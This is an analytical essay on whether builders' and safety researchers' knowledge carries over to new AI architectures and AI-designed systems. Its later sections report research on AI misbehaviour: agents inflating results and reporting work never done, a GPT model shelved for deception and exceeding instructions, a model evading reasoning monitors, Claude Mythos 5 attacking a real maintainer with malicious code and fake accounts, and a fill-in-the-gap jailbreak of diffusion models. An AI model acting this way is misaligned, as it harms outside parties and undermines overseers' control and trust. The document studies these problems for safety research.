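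Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1, says OpenAI made only three or four serious attempts to replace the transformer in about seven years. According to The Decoder, he thinks all the major laboratories keep improving the same design because they have to show constant progress to keep users and justify their spending on chips, because rigid divisions between teams make joint research difficult, and because pay is so high that researchers avoid projects that might put their jobs at risk. Tworek left to do riskier research, and his new company, Core Automation, wants AI researchers to do part of it. He therefore stands to gain if people believe that others have tried too little. But if his count is right, the transformer's long dominance is only weak evidence that nothing better exists, and builders at one of the leading laboratories have had little practice in judging replacements.

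OpenAI appears to be both continuing with the transformer and looking for a replacement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of text models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "it is going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But in June 2026 the company hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and jointly led Google's Gemini models, to lead its architecture research. Google had paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought him and some of his colleagues back, according to Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). OpenAI evidently expects his experience with transformers to help him find or recognize a different architecture, although he could also work on improving the transformer.

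### A better slope or a better start

In May 2026, Łukasz Kaiser debated the future of the transformer with Llion Jones, Mathias Lechner and Adrian Kosowski. Kaiser and Jones are two of the transformer's inventors. Lechner co-founded Liquid AI, which builds models with other architectures, and Kosowski co-invented the Dragon Hatchling architecture. Kaiser's standard for a challenger was that its error has to fall faster than the transformer's as computation grows. He gave little weight to whether it is ahead in small experiments.

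Suppose the transformer's error, above the lowest possible level, falls as C^−0.05, where C is computation measured in multiples of a small starting budget. A challenger wastes so much computation that it gets only a fiftieth of the benefit, but its error falls as (C/50)^−0.10. The two are equal when C^0.05 = (C/50)^0.10, which gives C = 50², or 2,500. For a challenger with exponent b, the general formula is

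C = 50^(b/(b − 0.05))

Small differences in the exponent have an enormous effect:

| Challenger's exponent b | Starting error, relative to the transformer's | Computation needed to draw level, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.48 | 2,500 |
| 0.08 | 1.37 | 34,000 |
| 0.07 | 1.32 | 880,000 |
| 0.06 | 1.26 | 16 billion |

If the first experiments use 10²¹ operations, the challenger with an exponent of 0.10 catches up at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what K2-Horizon's largest pretraining run used. The challenger with an exponent of 0.06 needs about 8 million times as much computation as that run, so in practice it never catches up. Yet it starts with the lowest error of the four challengers, so a builder who ranked them by one small experiment would get the order exactly backwards.

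These figures support Kaiser's standard, but it is hard to apply because builders would have to distinguish an exponent of 0.06 from one of 0.07 using models small enough to train many times. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer met this standard when compared with the LSTM, but they ran their experiments years after the transformer had replaced it. A new architecture with the same exponent and a better starting point might still halve the cost of every run. But builders can get gains of that size while keeping most of a familiar design, as Moonshot did with K3, so they have less reason to risk replacing it completely.

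BDH has not yet clearly met the standard. Pathway describes BDH's scaling laws as "Transformer-like", which suggests a similar slope, although Kosowski and colleagues found that BDH learned more from each token of data. Kaiser has since reproduced the ARC-AGI-1 result and said Pathway shows that architecture, like scale, can drive progress. Pathway lists him among its investors and advisers, so he has a stake in the outcome.

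Kaiser's standard also leaves out speed and price, Mercury 3's main advantages, because a curve of training error does not measure them. Both matter more as reinforcement learning grows, because the model has to generate its own training data. A diffusion model with a slightly worse slope in pretraining could make up for it by producing many more attempts per hour.

### Scott Alexander's argument about delay

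In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that artificial general intelligence need not be far off even if, as some people think, language models cannot lead to it. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take another nine years. He also gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years.

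The second figure follows if the present is a random moment in the transformer's reign. Let t be the years that have passed and T the total length of the reign. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. For the transformer to last at least s more years, T must be at least t + s, so t/T must be no more than t/(t + s). The probability of that is

P = t/(t + s)

With t = 9 and s = 3, the transformer has a 9/12, or 75 per cent, chance of lasting three more years and a 25 per cent chance of being replaced in that time. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the same rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance in a little over five years. He points out that people who expect language models to succeed think it will take about three to five years.

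The exact form of the rule matters little over such a short period. If the risk of replacement were the same every year and the odds reached 50 per cent at nine years, the chance within three years would be 21 per cent. The choice of starting date matters far more. Astral Codex Ten also lists chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024, as a landmark. Someone who thinks the missing step is that size would use t = 2 and get 60 per cent, while someone who thinks it must be as big as the multi-layer neural networks of 1967 would use t = 59 and get 5 per cent. The rule can't be used to determine how large a change is necessary, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

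The rule also leaves out how much effort goes into the search. Alexander thinks the growing number of AI researchers, and eventually AI systems doing research, will bring the next advance sooner than the rule predicts. Tworek's account suggests a smaller effect, because most of the new researchers at the large laboratories work on the same design. But AMI Labs raised over $1 billion for its alternative, and so did Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to get intelligence from reinforcement learning without human data.

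A new method would also need time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that builders spent most of those years scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up", so any large laboratory could quickly give a new method enough computation. Recent experience partly supports him. Moonshot went from a small test of Kimi Delta Attention to K3 in nine months, and DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 within four months. But K3 still used some full attention, and R1 left the transformer unchanged.

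A deeper change would probably take longer. Huxiu reports Shazeer's point that an improvement in a small model may disappear at the largest scale, and that several good ideas may not work well together. Builders then have to judge from a single run at the largest scale which part helped. Cautious builders would therefore increase the scale in stages. If each tenfold increase took three months, they would need a year to go from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Poor use of the hardware would add to the delay. If a new design used 4 per cent of a chip's capacity where a transformer used 40, a cluster of 100,000 chips would do only as much useful work as 10,000 chips running a transformer.

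A laboratory that owns computing power doesn't necessarily have the right data either. It could train a diffusion model on the text it already has, but it could not turn that text into the first-person video a world model needs. Alexander's premise therefore holds up well for diffusion and fairly well for the matrix version of BDH. It is much weaker for LeCun's approach, and weaker still for anything that needs new chips. The delay in most of these cases would still be perhaps one to three years, which is short compared with the decades some critics of language models have in mind.

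Alexander also argues that laboratories will not risk a new approach while scaling still works. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing ideas, after which progress would resume where it had left off. Recovering that fast would require them to recognize the right idea quickly. In the table above, the best challenger starts with an error 48 per cent higher than the transformer's and falls behind the other three in the first test. A laboratory under pressure to recover within months might well reject it.

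He expects a new method to progress "at the same rate" as language models did. If he is right, forecasting judgement would carry over even to a new architecture, because builders could extend the present trend. But the change from LSTMs to transformers made the trend line steeper. A successor that met Kaiser's standard would do the same, so forecasts based on the transformer's slope would be too low.

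## Systems designed largely by automated AI research

People designed the diffusion models, JEPA and the Dragon Hatchling, and they had reasons for each part, even if some were wrong. If AI systems did most of the research, builders might recognize every part of the result without knowing why the parts work well together. How much of their knowledge carries over depends on which research steps AI does and how well people can understand its findings.

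### Who does the research in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. In five broader steps, the work in late 2026 divides roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Having the idea | Mostly people; agents suggest many ideas, but few good ones |
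| Writing the code | Mostly AI, under human direction |
| Running the experiment | AI for many smaller experiments; people with AI's help for the largest |
| Interpreting the result | Both, and people have to check AI's conclusions |
| Deciding to scale up | People |

The evidence is strongest for coding. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) reported that the vast majority of people its author met at frontier laboratories coded entirely through AI, and increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code too. The last row relies mostly on what people in the field say about their own work.

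AI has also begun to help with whole stages of training. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the release's 81-page system card does not mention this. Outsiders therefore have little idea which decisions about Luna an AI made.

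### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a leading laboratory comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

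The main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that index scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

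METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

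Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Accepting METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year therefore depends largely on trusting METR. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

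Anthropic also published late, in an August document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa describes a less confident private version, from which METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

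Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms, so their growth rates add. Let compute grow at rate c and algorithms improve at rate s. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve at a rate of

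2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If c is half of s, the factor is 2.5, and if they are equal, it is 3. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation is fixed, results grow with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold increase in results would take 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, though METR regards this as very loose evidence. The amount of work required also depends on the weights assumed. A 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms would take 6.3 times the work if the two inputs have equal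 weight, but only 3.4 times if researchers' work has a weight of three quarters.

Public data offer only limited evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In an experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Both groups had AI, so this measures only the gain from a newer model, on a task with an obvious score. *Q* (2026), a survey of public discoveries, finds that discoveries of software vulnerabilities have accelerated sharply. It finds no dramatic acceleration for optimizations, which are closer to builders' work, though laboratories may be keeping their own optimizations secret.

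### Inventing a training method and writing a paper

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something comparable to a recent human innovation (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The innovation was SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

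On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. But it slowed training, so at equal running time it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs with a useless method will, on average, appear to improve scores by 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups explained the new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little.

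Newer models had learned about SDPO from their training data, but they did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not mention doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The models therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents less well-defined work: the research questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

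The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. For example, one agent worked out why four rented machines kept crashing and fixed the problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Each tested its most ambitious hypotheses on small datasets and gave them up within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

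Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But a larger test in other sciences had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on directions proposed by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

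These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, which is based mostly on tasks with clear answers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from trying many small changes and measuring the results, agents with poor judgement can still speed it up a lot. Laboratories also have stronger models than the ones in these tests. For now, though, experienced builders are still needed, partly because agents lack judgement, such as knowing when an experiment is too weak to settle a question.

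### Tworek's estimate of two years

Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, wants his company, Core Automation, to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In an interview transcribed by 许, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he roughly estimates that human researchers will play an important part in AI research for at least two more years, although the headline gives two years as all the time they have left.

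He expects people to remain important because agents carry out clear instructions very well but have poor ideas. He says no model yet understands AI as deeply as a person who has worked on it for ten years. At Core Automation, people therefore still decide what to try, and agents help them try it quickly. But he also expects people's role to shrink because research could become much faster. Cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times as fast.

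A month-long experiment can become 30 times faster only if every part of it speeds up. If 20 days went on coding and 10 on waiting for a model to train, instant coding would make the experiment only three times as fast. Tworek also has a company to promote, but his point about effort is plausible. New architectures used to take a lot of work to program, which discouraged people from trying them, and automated coding removes part of that obstacle. AI could therefore help to replace the transformer even before AI can come up with good ideas of its own.

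### Whether people understand machine-made designs

After a machine search, a builder may have a formula or program short enough to follow, know why it works, and be able to repair it when it fails. She can have any of these without the others. For example, Kasper's engineers could examine every part of Canon's aligner but did not see why it printed better. The builders of the gas laser got it working with wrong ideas about which features mattered.

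In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google searched for a better transformer by randomly changing its program, training each version briefly and keeping the best. The result, Primer, had two main improvements. The original feed-forward block sets negative numbers to zero, and Primer also squares the positive ones. It also mixes each number in a query, key or value with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding tokens. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched the performance of an older transformer design with about a quarter of the training computation.

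Both changes are easy to read, and there is a partial explanation for the squaring. A gated function multiplies two numbers calculated from the same input, as in max(0, u) × v. If u and v are equal, the result is Primer's function, max(0, u)², so the search had found a function related to ones that already worked. NVIDIA later used the squared function in its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4. Kimi Linear mixes neighbouring queries, keys and values as Primer does, though its builders may have taken the idea from other work on linear attention.

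Another Google team, led by Xiangning Chen, searched for an optimizer in 2023. The winning program contained steps that people could remove without harm, including an arcsine. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. After the researchers had tidied it up, the optimizer, Lion, was short:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

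Here g is the gradient for a weight w, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

About eight months later, Lizhang Chen and colleagues explained Lion by proving that it in effect minimizes the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The sign pushes a weight with a force of 1 and weight decay pulls it back with a force of λ|w|, so growth stops when |w| = 1/λ, which is 10 if λ = 0.1. A builder who knows this can predict what changing λ will do. Google used Lion in a model for search advertising, but DeepSeek chose Muon, which people designed, for most of V4.

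The reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 is much harder to read. People normally decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and write the formula that updates it. Oh's team at Google DeepMind instead had each agent output extra numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network used what happened after each action to set targets for those numbers and for the agent's choices. The team trained many agents in many games and adjusted the second network so that agents learning from it would score higher.

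The rule developed on 57 Atari games beat the leading human-designed rules on those games, and it also worked in games that the team had not used to develop it. But the rule consists of a network's weights, so nobody can read it as a formula. The team found that the unlabelled numbers tended to change sharply before rewards and before changes in how certain an agent was about its next action. It also found that the rule uses predictions about later moments to set targets for earlier ones, as many human-designed methods do. These findings only partly explain the rule, and they don't let anyone fix it by editing a line. People can repeat the search with different games, and the team got a stronger rule by adding more varied ones. Published recipes for leading language models, such as DeepSeek's, still use update rules that people wrote.

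AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program. Software scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. One of its results decides which machine in Google's data centres should run a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

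−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

The last two terms add up to at least 2 and are smallest when c and m are equal. A job that needs 20 per cent of each resource scores −2.4, while one that needs 10 per cent of the processor and 40 per cent of the memory scores −4.75. The formula therefore gives lower scores to machines where the job would use up one resource and leave the other idle. Google said the formula recovered on average 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources. Its engineers preferred the formula to a neural network partly because they could understand and debug it. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training, which shortened the training by about 1 per cent.

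Searches for whole architectures have produced less. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues had AI agents run 1,773 experiments on small language models, and reported 106 new linear attention designs that did better than the human-designed one they started from. The best relied mainly on familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. In Karpathy's *Autoresearch*, from 2026, an agent repeatedly edited the training code of a small transformer. Its successful changes included new constants for AdamW and a multiplier in the normalization of queries and keys. Builders can read and test such changes one by one. Another of the successful changes was a different random seed, which shows that a search can mistake luck for an improvement. The leading laboratories' unpublished architectures could include larger AI-designed changes that outsiders don't know about.

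In mathematics, people can quickly follow an AI's result when it is readable. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had warned that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof contains every step of the argument, so specialists can use it to look for a better one. By contrast, a record of 10,000 training runs shows which design performed best but may not explain why.

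### Losing skill by delegating

Builders who let AI do most of the work may also lose the skill to judge or repair what it makes. In an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group was only slightly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code.

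This experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it cannot show whether experts forget what they already know. Some evidence that they do comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

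Programmers have come to rely on AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that experienced developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI, although they believed it made them faster. METR could not complete a follow-up, partly because developers refused to do tasks without AI. Their refusal shows that they value AI, but not that they have lost the skill to work without it.

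People have often given up skills without regretting it. Most programmers can't write the machine instructions that a compiler produces, but they seldom need to because compilers are very reliable. AI agents that exaggerate their results are not yet as reliable. If AI fixed 99 faults out of 100, an engineer would practise only on the hundredth, which would probably be the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 among operators of automated factories.

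Automated research could affect new builders more than experienced ones. Junior researchers have traditionally picked up tacit knowledge by writing code, running small experiments and working out why some failed, and agents can now do much of that work. A laboratory might therefore train too few people to succeed today's experts, even if those experts can still catch an agent's mistakes.

### Explanations from the AI itself

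Systems designed by AI may also be easier to understand than many designed by people. People often adopt a component because it works, without finding out why it does. An AI agent can record every experiment, write a tutorial for each change and answer new employees' questions. It can also run the tedious experiments that people skip, such as removing each part in turn. Builders would then have better documentation than they have now and could use it to learn how to repair the system.

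A clear explanation can be false. Sol and Fable 5 both wrote detailed accounts of mechanisms that contributed little to their scores. People make similar mistakes, as the standard explanation of μP shows, so builders already know some ways to check an explanation.

Builders can test an explanation for a gain by removing the part said to cause it and retraining the model, but they need enough runs for the test to be useful. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between three runs with the part and three without has a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too large to be confident of a one-point gain. With 32 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.25 points.

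A harder test is to have the AI predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. For example, an explanation of Lion that mentions the limit 1/λ implies that doubling λ will halve the largest weight the optimizer can sustain. People independent of the agent that wrote the explanation should choose the experiments, because the agent could otherwise pick cases where its account happens to work. For a mathematical claim, a proof checker can verify the proof, but it cannot show that the theorem's assumptions hold for a real network.

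Builders could also test whether an explanation helps people repair a system. They could introduce a fault, give the explanation to half of a group of engineers, and compare how many in each half fix the fault without AI. This would show whether the engineers had learned something useful or merely found the explanation convincing. The experiment would be affordable for small models. At the largest scale, laboratories can seldom repeat a training run, so builders would have to assume that an explanation they had checked on small models still held for the large one.

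## Whether safety findings about present models carry over

Builders could know exactly how to train a successor and still be wrong about whether it will deceive them. What they know about deception and similar failures is behavioural knowledge, and it matters more for risk than anything they know about attention or scaling curves. It includes findings, such as that a certain model exceeds its instructions on long tasks, and methods for making such findings. Each method assumes something different about the system:

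| Method | What it needs | Where it would run into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Inputs and outputs | Systems whose weights change after the test |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network | A stable internal structure that researchers can learn to read | Architectures that store information in unfamiliar ways |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | A model that reasons in text | Models that reason in hidden states |
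| Alignment training, which demonstrates or rewards the behaviour builders want | Behaviour that generalizes from training to new situations | Systems that generalize differently from language models |

Behavioural tests assume the least about a model, since they require no knowledge of its architecture. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused some of the work, and a refusal reveals little about what a model would have done if it had accepted.

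### The argument for transfer

Some alignment researchers think most work on language models would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. They assume it would be at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and that people could train it to do particular things.

Under those assumptions, evaluators could run many existing tests on it directly. Researchers could also repeat their experiments, such as those in which they trained language models to pursue hidden goals and then asked colleagues to find the goals. The results might differ for a new system, but researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the experiments.

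The argument extends to interpretability. Many of its methods break a network's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. This should work on other designs too, because a general system does not need all its knowledge for any one task. Different networks trained on data about the same world may also form similar internal representations. If so, researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's representations into terms they know from language models. Language models will probably also help build their successors, so making them more honest now could improve whatever comes next. But more honest models could also help people build dangerous systems faster.

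People who make this argument acknowledge that it has a serious weakness, because other systems may generalize differently. A questionnaire that reliably detects sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, might predict nothing about a system that did not learn from human text. Evaluators could still get a score from it, so they might not notice that it had stopped working. They would need new evidence that the score predicts behaviour. A bad habit that researchers deliberately train into the new system might also differ from one that arises naturally.

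Diffusion language models are a small example of safety findings failing to carry over. In 2025, Zichen Wen and colleagues found that these models often complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a partly written answer with gaps to fill. An ordinary model writes from left to right, so it can begin with a refusal. A diffusion model also has to fit its words to the text after each gap, which makes refusing harder. Safety training had taught these models to refuse harmful requests asked in the ordinary way, so an evaluator who used only tests designed for left-to-right models would have missed the problem.

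### Interpretability tools on other architectures

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three tools designed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs with a memory of fixed size. The first tool, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers v to the output of one of its layers:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

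h is the layer's list of numbers at the point where the model answers a multiple-choice question. If an entry of h averages 0.8 in sycophantic answers and 0.3 in other answers, the corresponding entry of v is 0.5. Researchers add a multiple of v to encourage the behaviour, or subtract one to discourage it.

Steering worked on the recurrent models, but often more weakly than on transformers. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of about the same size. It had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their memory is compact. They could also steer a model through its memory, but combining the two methods added little.

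The tuned lens translates each layer's numbers into a guess at the next token, so researchers can watch the prediction develop from layer to layer. It also worked on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that have the residual path it relies on. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 have changed that path, so the lens may need more adjustment for them than it did for Mamba.

For the third test, the team fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correctly when the name was Alice. They then trained probes, simple formulas that read an answer from the model's internal numbers, using only prompts with Alice. The probes could still detect the right answer in prompts with Bob, even though the model gave the wrong one. On harder questions, the probes ranked a true answer above a false one more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This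 is encouraging for efforts to detect lying in successor models.

Later work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues, presented in 2025, supports the idea that different networks form similar representations. They found that most of the features they extracted from a transformer and a Mamba model were similar. The two models also used similar mechanisms to continue repeated text, but Mamba stored information about a token one position later, so a researcher who recognized the mechanism could still look for it in the wrong place.

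Explaining a model's behaviour in detail is harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many techniques do not apply directly to recurrent models, because researchers would have to trace causes through a memory that changes at every token. Mixtures of experts cause a different problem. To find out what part of a network does, researchers often copy that part's activity from one run into another and see how the output changes. In a mixture of experts, the copied activity can also make later routers pick different experts, so it is hard to tell which change affected the output. Kimi K3 poses both problems. The largest recurrent model that Paulo and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, while K3 has 400 times as many, and they did not test hybrids.

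### From one model to the next

Findings should carry over most easily between successive models from one company, since the same people train them in similar ways, but even there the record is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

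OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra was fit for release did not carry over to the next version, but its test methods did, because they revealed the problem before any customer used the new version.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows how it could become harder to apply safety findings to later models. OpenAI reported that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But its system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Two models with similar scores may therefore behave differently outside the tests.

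Early tests can also miss problems in the model they examine. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who is careful but leads climbers to more dangerous places. Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent within the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only during that later use, because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a short time.

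### AISI's replay of its July 2026 incident

The most detailed comparison of several generations resulted from an accident during a routine test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. According to the *Incident Report* from UK AISI, its staff noticed unusual data transfers during the test on 28 July 2026. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

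In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

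With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking when it continued the task, and did so in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions. When the team added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have misjudged what the model would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they lacked the training details to confirm this. If so, alignment training can fail to carry over even within one model.

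The team also built 100 other simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Results from both model families suggest that forecasting is difficult. Predicting Mythos 5's behavior from Opus 4.8's would have greatly underestimated its attack rate, and predicting later Claude models' behavior from Mythos 5's would have greatly overestimated theirs. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, however, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. The models' reasoning was more informative than the scores. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, which suggested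 that a more capable model might attack. Opus 5 usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

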